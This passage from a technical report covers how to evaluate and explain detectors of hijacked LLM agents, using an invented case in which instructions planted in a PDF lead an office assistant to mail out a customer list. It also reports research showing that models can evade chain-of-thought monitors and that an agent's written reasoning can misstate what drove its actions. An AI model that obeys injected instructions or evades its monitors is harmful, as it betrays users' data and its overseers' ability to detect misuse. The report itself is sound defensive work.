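Next, the company should split the data by task and by tool. If invoices from the same supplier appear in both training and test data, the detector may only have to recognise that supplier. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Abbasi and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when it was tested on new tasks. A separate split should withhold some tools from training, and the company should report tool coverage for both splits. It also helps to run a simple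 word-based classifier on the same data. If its score is nearly perfect, the test probably contains clues that real attacks would not.

The company should set the threshold before looking at the test results, and the number of alerts its analysts can handle is a sensible starting point. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chooses the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false-positive rate within a set limit. Suppose the invented company can spare ten hours a month, enough for 60 alerts at ten minutes each. If 18 of them are real, it can handle 42 false alarms in 9,980 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. Pramod and colleagues use a limit of 10%, which is convenient for comparing monitors but would give this company nearly 1,000 false alarms a month.

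A small test cannot confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.4%. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the company would need to test it on about 750 harmless sessions to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.4%. The budget should apply to each department as well as to the whole company. Otherwise, a detector could stay within the overall budget while constantly interrupting one team.

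Whether to measure a detector's false-alarm rate per call or per session also depends on what a flag triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a probe whose threshold would nominally flag 5% of harmless calls. Because each session contained many calls, 59% of sessions had at least one flag. The 5% is a fair guide to the workload if a flag sends one call to an analyst, but the 59% is the relevant figure if a flag stops the agent.

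The results should state the number of alerts per 1,000 sessions at several plausible attack rates, because the company doesn't know its own attack rate. They should give false-positive rates separately for ordinary sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks. They should also give recall separately for each kind of attack, because it can vary widely. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's simple classifier caught 88.0% of hijacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which it did so briefly and then returned to its task. F1 is a poor headline figure because, like precision, it changes with the share of attacks in the test. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), precision at detecting ordinary agent failures was 97% to 99%, largely because 87% of the test runs were failures.

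For a detector meant to prevent harm, the company should also record when each alert arrives. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first alert falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In the invoice theft, that window runs from the search at step 5 to the email at step 7. All their monitors did poorly on this measure when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, even though the best of them separated harmful sessions from harmless ones well. The rule is too strict for an injection classifier, because a correct warning about the PDF at step 4 would count as too early, but it does identify alerts that arrive after the theft.

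The detector should then run silently on live traffic, recording alerts without stopping the agent or adding to the analysts' normal queue. Abbasi and colleagues advise checking a threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts, and a silent run is a practical way to do this. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the alert rate closely approximates the false-positive rate. If 10,000 sessions produce 400 alerts, the false-positive rate is about 4%, ten times the company's budget. A few people should still review the most serious alerts in case any are real attacks.

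A silent run is a poor way to measure recall, because it may include few attacks, and nobody will know about the ones the detector misses. The company can instead stage attacks on a copy of the assistant that has a fake customer list and cannot send mail outside the company. It should also replay rare legitimate jobs from old logs, such as the yearly mailing to the auditor, since a one-month trial may not include them.

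The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions, the tools, the log format or the detector. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* suggests scoring the changed agent against both the old record of normal behaviour and a new one. Each retest should include staged attacks as well as a count of alerts, because adjusting the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal can make the analysts' workload look normal while the detector misses most hijacks. When Abbasi and colleagues made this adjustment for a subject area that was new to the detector, using 200 unlabelled traces, the order-based detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27% at a 2% attack rate.

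## Explaining why a detector raised an alert

Even a well-tested detector gives the analyst only an alert and a score, so the analyst still has to find out what in the session triggered the alert. Some detectors are simple enough for the analyst to read their logic directly. For the rest, a separate program has to estimate which inputs mattered.

### Detectors that people can read

When a written rule triggers an alert, the rule itself is the explanation. If a rule permits the office assistant to mail only approved addresses, the alert for step 7 can show the rule and the unapproved address. A short decision tree, which sorts sessions through a series of yes-or-no questions, is almost as clear. The analyst can follow a session's path through the tree and see how a different answer would have changed the result.

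Most machine-learning detectors combine too many calculations for anyone to follow this way. Gradient boosting, for example, often adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. Explanations for such models are usually post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has reached its result.

For intrusion detection, Neupane and colleagues favour complex models with post-hoc explanations. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, instead prefer models that people can read, because a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and may not match what it does. They compared the two approaches on traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of malicious and harmless traffic that a model classifies correctly. A decision tree with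 nine nodes scored 83.6% and gradient boosting scored 86.4%. When they retrained both models without two misleading features, the tree's deficit grew from about 3 percentage points to 16.

A decision tree can also be too large to read. Tolay (2026, *Beyond Detection Accuracy*) tested detectors on traffic from internet-connected household and office devices. A single tree reached an F1 of 0.9854, almost the same as the 0.9856 of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model. However, each classification could depend on up to 20 conditions, more than most analysts would want to check for every alert.

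For the office assistant, the company could start with rules and a short decision tree, then add a more complex detector only if it catches staged attacks that the readable ones miss.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. When used to explain an alert, they divide the detector's score among its inputs.

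Suppose a detector scores the hijacked invoice session using three features: whether the recipient is new, whether the session contains an unusual file search, and how long the session is. The scores below are invented, and session length doesn't change any of them.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither a new recipient nor an unusual search | 0.05 |
| New recipient only | 0.25 |
| Unusual search only | 0.15 |
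| Both | 0.85 |

The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If the new recipient comes first, it raises the score by 0.20, and the search then raises it by 0.60. If the search comes first, it contributes 0.10 and the new recipient contributes 0.70. The averages are

new recipient = (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45

unusual search = (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35

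session length = 0.

For *n* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature *i*, *S* is a set of other features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are present. The sum covers every possible *S*. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the score.

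SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, presents the result as a simple model of the score:

*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼ*z*′ⱼ,

where φ₀ is the baseline score and *z*′ⱼ is 1 if feature *j* is present and 0 if it is absent. With both features present, this gives 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.85, which is correct. With only the new recipient, it gives 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, but the detector's real score is 0.25.

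The attributions sum correctly but don't show that only the combination is alarming. The new recipient alone raises the score by 0.20 from the baseline, and the search alone raises it by 0.10. The other 0.50 of the 0.80 rise appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. An analyst who learns that the new recipient is a legitimate auditor might subtract its 0.45 attribution from the score and get 0.40, which still looks suspicious, although the detector would score the search alone at only 0.15. Showing the table's four scores in the alert would prevent this mistake.

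The calculation also requires much more computing as the number of features grows, because *n* features have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about 550 billion for Tolay's 39 features. Practical versions of SHAP therefore use estimates or shortcuts, such as TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex detector near one alert. It makes many altered copies of the session, has the detector score them, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, often a weighted sum of the features, to those scores. This local surrogate model is the explanation. In Neupane and colleagues' notation, LIME chooses

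ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [*L*(*f*, *g*, *w*ˣ) + Ω(*g*)].

*G* is the set of candidate simple models, *L* measures how badly a candidate *g* matches the detector *f* on the copies weighted by *w*ˣ, and Ω penalises complicated candidates.

With equal weights on the four combinations in the invoice example, LIME's best-fitting sum gives the recipient 0.45 and the search 0.35, the same as SHAP. But it predicts a score of 0.73 for the hijacked session, below the actual 0.85, because a sum can't represent the interaction between the two features. If the combination with neither feature gets almost no weight because it is least like the alert, the attributions rise to about 0.70 and 0.60. These attributions therefore depend on how LIME measures similarity between sessions.

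Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It starts from a baseline input *x̄* and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, measuring along the way how strongly the score responds to each feature. The attribution for feature *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope along the path.

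The four invoice scores fit the smooth function

*f*(*r*, *s*) = 0.05 + 0.20*r* + 0.10*s* + 0.50*rs*,

where *r* is 1 for a new recipient and *s* is 1 for an unusual search. Between the baseline and the hijacked session, the slope for the recipient rises from 0.20 to 0.70, with an average of 0.45. The slope for the search rises from 0.10 to 0.60, with an average of 0.35. Integrated gradients therefore hides the combination in the same way as SHAP. It also relies on inputs that could never occur, since a recipient can't be half new.

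### Tests on real and recorded alerts

These methods often disagree outside such a small example, so researchers have tried to measure which ones work best. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a signature-based network monitor, generated the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a neural network on a balanced sample of these groups, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test examples correctly.

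They then explained its decisions on 2,000 examples with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT attributes a neural network's result to the inputs by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. The table shows averages for four of their measures.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' features (higher is better) |
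|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.362 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.025 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.177 | 2.17 | 34% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 2.26 | 68% |

The researchers measured faithfulness by replacing random groups of features with baseline values and checking whether the groups with larger attributions changed the model's output more. A faithful explanation should give a correlation near 1. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation among similar inputs. Complexity is lower when a few features receive most of the attribution. For the last column, analysts at the centre named five features they consider important, such as how often a signature normally matches, and the researchers counted how many each method ranked highly.

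DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity. Its faithfulness score is the strongest evidence for it, because that test compares the explanation with the model. Low sensitivity alone is weak evidence, because a method that gave every alert the same explanation would also have low sensitivity.

The overlap with analysts' features is weaker evidence for the explanations than Kalakoti and colleagues take it to be. If the model had learned a wrong cue, a faithful explanation would show that cue and score poorly on overlap. They also report a fifth measure, the share of total attribution that falls on the analysts' features. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25.28, which is implausibly large for a share. Positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel out in the total, which makes the ratio extremely large, so this measure is best ignored.

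Tolay kept the explanation method, TreeSHAP, fixed and varied the detector, using three tree-based models trained on CICIoT2023, a public set of traffic from 105 devices under 33 kinds of attack. To measure stability, Tolay made tiny changes to up to nine traffic measurements in 100 examples. A change counted only if the model's prediction stayed the same and its confidence moved by no more than 0.05. Stability in the table compares the top five features before and after the change. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

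| Detector | Time per explanation | Average overlap of top five features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.1 ms | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 140 ms | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 0.3 ms | 0.78 |

XGBoost was the fastest to explain but had the least stable list of top features. Its median overlap was 0.67, which corresponds to a change in one of the five features. The random forest, which combined 150 trees, was the most stable, but each explanation took nearly 500 times as long as for XGBoost. Tolay measured these times by explaining a batch of 5,000 examples once per model on an ordinary computer.

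Explaining every example can take too long for network traffic. Tolay estimates that explaining all 3.1 million examples in the main test set would take about 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. An agent produces far fewer alerts. At the slower speed, explaining the invented company's 118 alerts a month would take about 17 seconds, so the company should care more about whether the explanations are right than how long they take.

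Explaining only alerts saves time but leaves developers without explanations for missed attacks. Tolay also explained examples that the detector considered harmless but that scored above a very low threshold. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, this covered about 95% of missed attacks. It reduced the work of generating explanations by 15 to 23%, while explaining only alerts reduced it by about 51%. The study used this coverage to measure usefulness and didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

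### PROVEX: finding the links behind an alert

A list of features is a poor explanation for an alert from a detector that reads a provenance graph, because the evidence lies in how events connect. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) highlights the links responsible for an alert. It builds on KAIROS, a detector that uses a neural network to read a graph of a computer's processes, files and network connections. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before, and a poor prediction is a sign that the event is unusual. It groups events into 15-minute windows and raises an alert when related windows have a high enough total score.

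PROVEX then works through the alert in four steps:

1. It selects the 25 events in each window that KAIROS predicted worst.
2. A method called GraphMask gives each link in the graph a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights over 200 rounds, trying to preserve the anomaly score with as few links as possible.
3. PROVEX picks up to 20 processes, files or other nodes whose events have the highest total scores.
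4. Two more methods look for influential links around those nodes. One gives each link a single weight, while the other learns a range of plausible weights, because different sets of links can sometimes explain the same event.

Dhanuka and Rastogi tried PROVEX on one attack recorded in a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the attack, an nginx web server started a bash command shell, which then used a suspicious file and contacted an outside address. The researchers checked the weights by removing individual links from the graph and running the detector again.

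| Link removed | GraphMask weight | Fall in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx to bash | 0.85 | 78% | No |
| bash to the suspicious file | 0.79 | 52% | No |
| bash to the outside address | 0.72 | 41% | No |
| Remote-login program to its log | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler to a temporary file | 0.08 | 1% | Yes |

This is good evidence that GraphMask found links the detector relied on. The first three falls add up to 171%, which suggests that the links raised the score together, like the new recipient and the unusual search in the invoice example. Dhanuka and Rastogi also tested the links chosen by the method that gives single weights. Removing all these links reduced the model's probability by 0.82, and keeping only them reduced it by 0.15, so the probability depended mostly but not entirely on the chosen links.

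The evidence that explanations help analysts is only qualitative. Dhanuka and Rastogi compared the alert with and without explanations themselves and got some feedback from peers, but they didn't run a study with professional analysts. They noticed that a different starting point could change which links a method chose, but they didn't measure stability. The method that learns a range of weights was meant to address this, but the final report leaves out its uncertainty estimates, so an analyst can't tell a firm result from a tentative one. Explanations took about 3 to 5 seconds per event and could take tens of seconds for a whole alert.

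In a graph of the invoice session, a similar system might highlight the link from Halden's PDF to the recipient's address and the link from the customer file to the attachment. An analyst could understand these two links much faster than a list of scores. The company would first need a detector trained on graphs of agents' actions, since KAIROS analyzes operating-system events.

### Finding a detector that learned the wrong cue

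Explanations have been most useful to the people who build detectors, because they can show when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. A well-known early example is Trustee (Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), which builds a small decision tree that imitates a trained model, so that people can inspect the tree for suspicious shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues used it to find such problems in published network security models.

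Nadeem and colleagues show how an explanation can reveal that a detector relies on a wrong cue. They trained their botnet detector on CTU-13, a public dataset of traffic from deliberately infected virtual machines alongside harmless traffic. SHAP showed that the detector relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the connection's start time. The nine-node tree also used the source port and start time.

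The last two, start time and source port, made little sense as signs of an attack. The start time was a count of seconds since 1970, so every future connection would have a value that was absent from the training data. Moving the start time of one harmless connection four weeks earlier changed the detector's classification from malicious, with a probability of 65%, to harmless, with a probability of 94%. Operating systems usually assign source ports arbitrarily, but the infected machines in CTU-13 had used only a small range of them. The detector had partly learned when and on which machines researchers had run the malware.

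Retraining without these two features reduced gradient boosting's balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 74.4% and the small tree's from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above guessing. Nadeem and colleagues rightly argue that this was an improvement, because the original performance would disappear on new traffic. Ordinary testing on CTU-13 would not have revealed the problem, since the test data contained the same clues. The team also found that several recent and fairly popular studies had used the same features.

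The recurring phrases and user identities in AgentDrift are similar clues. If attributions for a few hundred of the office assistant's alerts kept highlighting one account name, the detector's developers would know to investigate that name.

A high attribution, however, is only a starting point for investigation. In Tolay's study, XGBoost's built-in measure of importance was concentrated on a feature called "Number", whose median was 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. Such round values could be an artifact of data preparation, although Tolay found no proof either way. Retraining XGBoost without this feature changed its F1 by less than 0.0001, so other features evidently served just as well. The dataset could still be flawed, because those features could contain the same artifact.

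### How explanations mislead analysts

Different methods can explain the same alert differently. Nadeem and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on 140 connections and found that the two methods' top three features differed 25.5% of the time. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to the connection's state, a code for how the connection had progressed, while LIME gave that feature almost none. LIME also gave very low weights to all the features of nearly every connection. The researchers interpret these low weights as a sign of low confidence in LIME's approximation, but an analyst might take them to mean that nothing about the connection mattered.

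Explanations may also be less stable for attacks than for harmless activity. For all three detectors in Tolay's test, tiny changes altered the size of the attributions more for attacks than for harmless examples. For the decision tree, the average change was about 28% for attacks and 5% for harmless examples. The overlap of the top five features was not consistently worse for attacks, so an analyst could trust which features appear near the top more than their exact percentages.

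Some disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A detector always receives a value for every feature, so an explanation method needs baseline values to represent a feature's absence. In the invoice example, the baseline was a session with no new recipient and no unusual search. Suppose the company instead compared the hijacked session with one from the sales team, which writes to new people every day. That baseline includes a new recipient and scores 0.25. Because both sessions now have a new recipient, that feature's attribution falls from 0.45 to 0, and the search accounts for the whole 0.60 difference in score. Both explanations are correct, but an analyst could easily misread either one without knowing the baseline, so the alert should include it.

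Even a correct attribution can be useless if the feature means nothing to the analyst. In the false alarm that Nadeem and colleagues examined, SHAP's top two features were "State = 54" and "SrcBytes = 186". These didn't explain the mistake until the researchers found that, in the training data, both values appeared almost only in malicious traffic. An analyst handling a live alert may not have that data. The problem is worse for neural networks such as Trajectory Guard that turn a session into a list of numbers, because no single number corresponds to anything in the trace.

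For agents, it is better to explain the score in terms of steps. The company could remove step 5, the search for the customer list, and run the detector on the remaining trace. If the score drops sharply, the alert can point to that step in plain language. The same test can also check a language-model monitor, which can write a fluent reason for its alert even if that reason did not produce its verdict. If the monitor cites the search but still raises the alert without it, the written reason is incomplete or wrong. Removing a single step can miss combinations and can leave a trace that no longer makes sense, so it helps to test pairs of steps too.

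Finally, an explanation can make a false alarm look convincing. After the attack in the PROVEX test, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, including unusual activity by a maintenance process. PROVEX faithfully highlighted the links that had produced the score, as it had for the real attack. Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that an explanation might "justify a false positive" in this way. Of the invented company's 118 monthly alerts, 100 would be false alarms, and many of their explanations could look as specific as those for the 18 alerts about real hijacks.

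An explanation can still help an analyst dismiss a false alarm if it shows something the analyst can check. If the alert names the maintenance process, for example, the analyst can look at the maintenance schedule. The deciding evidence is then the schedule, not the size of the attribution. Nadeem and colleagues also describe research in which attackers changed an explanation without changing the model's verdict, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss an alert just because its explanation looks harmless.

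## Explaining why the agent acted as it did

An analyst who knows why the detector raised an alert on step 7 still has to find out why the assistant mailed the customer list. The same attribution methods, applied to the agent's own model, can give a correct result and still miss the cause, because much of what an agent reads comes from its own earlier actions. In this analysis, the input is everything the agent had read and the output is the `send_mail` call.

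By step 7, the assistant had already searched for the list and opened it. Those steps make mailing the list much more likely, so an attribution may assign them most of the influence, but the analyst still needs to know why the assistant searched. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant also copied the outside address into its notes at step 5. The call at step 7 has a probability of 90% given the full trace, and 80% after the analyst deletes the PDF's text but keeps steps 5 and 6, so the PDF looks unimportant. If the analyst instead removed the planted text and let the assistant continue from step 4, it would never search for the list, and the probability of mailing it would fall to nearly zero. Deleting text from a finished trace measures only the text's direct effect on step 7, while rerunning the session also captures its effect through the steps in between.

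The cause may also lie outside the agent's steps. Wang and colleagues point out that a run can go wrong because of problems that were there before it started, such as unclear instructions or a badly configured role.

### "From Features to Actions"

In *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole agent runs. For the single predictions, they trained two classifiers to recognise advertisements for IT jobs and measured how consistently the most important words kept their ranking when the input changed slightly. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple word-based model and 0.61 for a neural network. This measures how stable the explanations are, not whether they are right.

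The agent traces came from 50 airline customer-service runs and 33 web-research runs. GPT-5 read each trace without seeing whether the task had succeeded, and judged whether the agent had made any of six kinds of error. One kind was a state-tracking error, such as continuing to plan around a flight the agent had already cancelled. In the airline runs, state-tracking errors appeared in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. Airline runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest.

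The 2.7 ratio is rough. It fits state-tracking errors in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs, the true ratio could be from about 1.2 to 6. In the web-research runs, these errors were slightly less common in failures, but only two of those runs succeeded. A language model assigned all the labels. The failures were also ordinary ones, not attacks, and a hijacked assistant could track its state correctly while stealing the customer list.

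Chaduvula and colleagues also applied SHAP to GPT-5's labels for the airline runs. SHAP ranked the kinds of error by how well they predicted failure overall, but it could not show where a particular run had gone wrong because each label covered a whole run. They conclude that explanations of agents should be based on traces. That is sensible, but they did not test GPT-5's diagnoses against errors at known steps, so the study doesn't show how accurate trace-based explanations are.

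### Tracing an action through the log

The method that takes the least work is to trace the harmful call's details back through the log, as on a provenance graph. In the invoice session, this leads to Halden's PDF. The PDF contains both the outside address and the words "customer list", which the assistant searched for at step 5, and the user's request contains neither.

The address is much stronger evidence than the search terms, because an exact match on a long address is unlikely to be a coincidence, while "customer list" is an ordinary phrase. Neither match proves that the assistant would have behaved differently without the PDF.

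*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to attribute a failure to the first upstream error that the trace supports, and warns against blaming the last visible one. In the invoice session, the email is the last visible error, but the assistant first departed from its task at step 5, right after reading the PDF.

### Replaying the session

A replay changes one part of a recorded session and runs the agent again from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this to failed runs. A language model proposes *K* small corrections to one step. For each, the system keeps the earlier steps unchanged and re-executes all the later ones. The step's causal responsibility score is

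CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the *K* corrections makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

This is a good way to find fixes, but it can attribute responsibility to too many steps. Editing step 1 so that the assistant skipped Halden's message would also have prevented the theft, although nothing was wrong with step 1.

One replay is also weak evidence, because an agent can act differently on the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step using the same model and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Rerunning from an early step lets every later step vary too, so early steps can look more responsible than they are. The method has a rule to correct for this and uses Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown.

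Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, consider replay impractical in most situations because it needs extra runs and an environment that is reproducible at every step. This is a serious problem for an agent that browsed live websites, but much less so for the invoice assistant, which has only five tools. The company can copy the relevant mail and files and substitute a version of `send_mail` that sends nothing. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) expresses the stricter view that attribution needs an actual rerun. That standard is right for a firm claim about cause, but an analyst deciding whether to stop an agent can't wait for a rerun.

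### AgentDoG: diagnosis and attribution without a replay

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes small models fine-tuned to classify a trace as safe or unsafe and then label where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. For the invoice theft, suitable labels would be "indirect prompt injection", "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" and "privacy and confidentiality harm". The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter version assigned the right label on the 250 unsafe traces in ATBench, a synthetic test set.

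| Part of the diagnosis | Possible labels | AgentDoG | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 8 | 82.0% | 41.6% |
| How the agent went wrong | 14 | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| Harm | 10 | 58.4% | 38.0% |

An analyst could use the source label as a first guess, but the label for how the agent went wrong is incorrect about two times in three. The comparison also favours AgentDoG, because the same process generated its training data and ATBench, although with different tools, and because the general models were not trained to use these labels.

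A separate method looks for the text that drove a particular action. It comes from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) and works in two stages. The first stage reveals the trace one step at a time and measures how much each step raises the log-probability of the action:

Δᵢ = log *p*(action | steps 1 to *i*) − log *p*(action | steps 1 to *i* − 1).

Suppose the search for the customer list has a probability of 0.5% before the assistant reads Halden's PDF and 60% afterwards. Step 4 then scores ln(0.60/0.005) ≈ 4.8, far more than it would if the PDF were an ordinary invoice.

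The second stage scores each sentence in the most influential steps by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when the sentence is removed. "Hold" measures how well the sentence supports the action when it is the only context. If removing the planted request lowers the action's probability from 60% to 0.6%, the request's Drop is ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Removing the invoice total would change the probability very little, so its Drop would be close to zero.

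In one of *AgentDoG*'s three case studies, a recruitment agent schedules an interview after reading a CV that falsely claims to have passed automated validation. The method gives its highest sentence scores to the false claim and the instruction beside it. In another, an agent has to send money to someone whose name matches three contacts, and it guesses which one the user meant. The fine-tuned model ranks this guess among the three most influential steps, while the original model picks the message confirming the payment instead.

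These examples are encouraging, but *The Why Behind the Action* tested the method on only eight constructed traces. Three more case studies are too few to estimate its accuracy. In *AgentDoG*, the monitor's own model also supplied the probabilities, so the scores show which text made the action likely for that model. The agent under investigation may respond differently.

### Comparing a failed run with successful ones

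Yeh and colleagues avoid replays by learning what successful runs look like. Their method, OAT, turns each step into a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal state. It learns how these lists change over a successful run, then measures how far each step of a failed run departs from its prediction:

*e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²,

where *h*ₜ represents the actual step and *ĥ*ₜ the predicted one. It marks a step as an error if *e*ₜ exceeds a threshold set on successful runs.

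OAT learned from about 100 successful tool-using runs. On 88 failed runs from the same benchmark, its F1 for finding the faulty steps was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. But isolation forest, an older anomaly-detection method that examined each step separately, reached 0.411. Most of OAT's improvement over GPT-5 therefore seems to come from learning from successful runs, and little from modelling how the steps develop. On failures from unfamiliar multi-agent systems, OAT's F1 was only about 0.22.

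In the invoice session, this approach might flag steps 5 to 7 as unusual. The analyst would still have to find the PDF, which may look like any other invoice until someone reads the planted text.

### How often attribution finds the cause

The unfamiliar failures in OAT's test came from Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Experts read failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

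The methods were more useful in aggregate. On the hand-built systems, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual failures. This could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but a security analyst usually has to explain one incident.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that is closer to security work. It contains 1,351 traces, of which 532 end in unsafe actions. The rest end in refusals or in actions that serve the user's task. Each trace is labelled with the primary cause of the final behaviour, which could be a user's message, a tool result or something in memory.

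They tested two simple methods. Leave-one-out deletes each earlier part of the trace in turn and measures how much less likely the final behaviour becomes. The incremental method reveals the trace step by step, like the first stage of AgentDoG's attribution. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour to explain | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
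| Unsafe action | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Unsafe action, cause immediately before it | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Unsafe action, cause further back | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| Action that serves the user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |

Leave-one-out does well when the cause comes immediately before the unsafe action, but it misses most earlier causes. One likely reason is that it leaves all the other steps in place, so it measures only direct effects. In the invoice session, the PDF comes three steps before the email but directly before the search. An analyst should therefore first ask what caused the search at step 5, then follow the trace forwards to the theft.

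The same limitation affects attempts to recover the whole chain of events. On the AgentDojo traces, leave-one-out's top three results contained 80% of the intermediate steps that carried out the unsafe action, but only 23% of the steps that passed on the attacker's influence. The second figure comes from just 30 traces.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to help label the traces, and they accept that some traces have other plausible explanations. The 54% also isn't evidence of progress over Who&When's 14%, because the tasks, labels and methods differ.

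### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the assistant wrote at step 5 that Halden's document had asked for the customer list, the analyst would know where to look. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its behaviour. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, a model often wrote that it had recognised an injection and then took no precaution against it.

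Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call that followed and its result. If the assistant wrote that it was checking supplier records and then opened the customer file, the mismatch would be useful evidence even though the statement was false.

A model's chain of thought may be a less reliable source in newer models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that its behaviour is harder to predict or detect by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*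 adds that monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI says models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Forkast reports that chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Controllability usually means a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request, so the increase could make evasion easier, although Forkast describes it as an improvement.

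These results make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence, though they don't show that Astra conceals its reasoning during ordinary work. An analyst should follow up a suspicious statement in the log, but should not close an alert just because the log contains none. A company that replaces its agent's model should recheck how well the written reasoning matches the agent's actions.

### Explanations derived from activations

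If a company runs the model itself, the model's activations are another possible source. A natural language autoencoder tries to translate them into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a design with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an input word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. At step 5, the verbaliser might write that the model is following a document's instruction to collect customer data.

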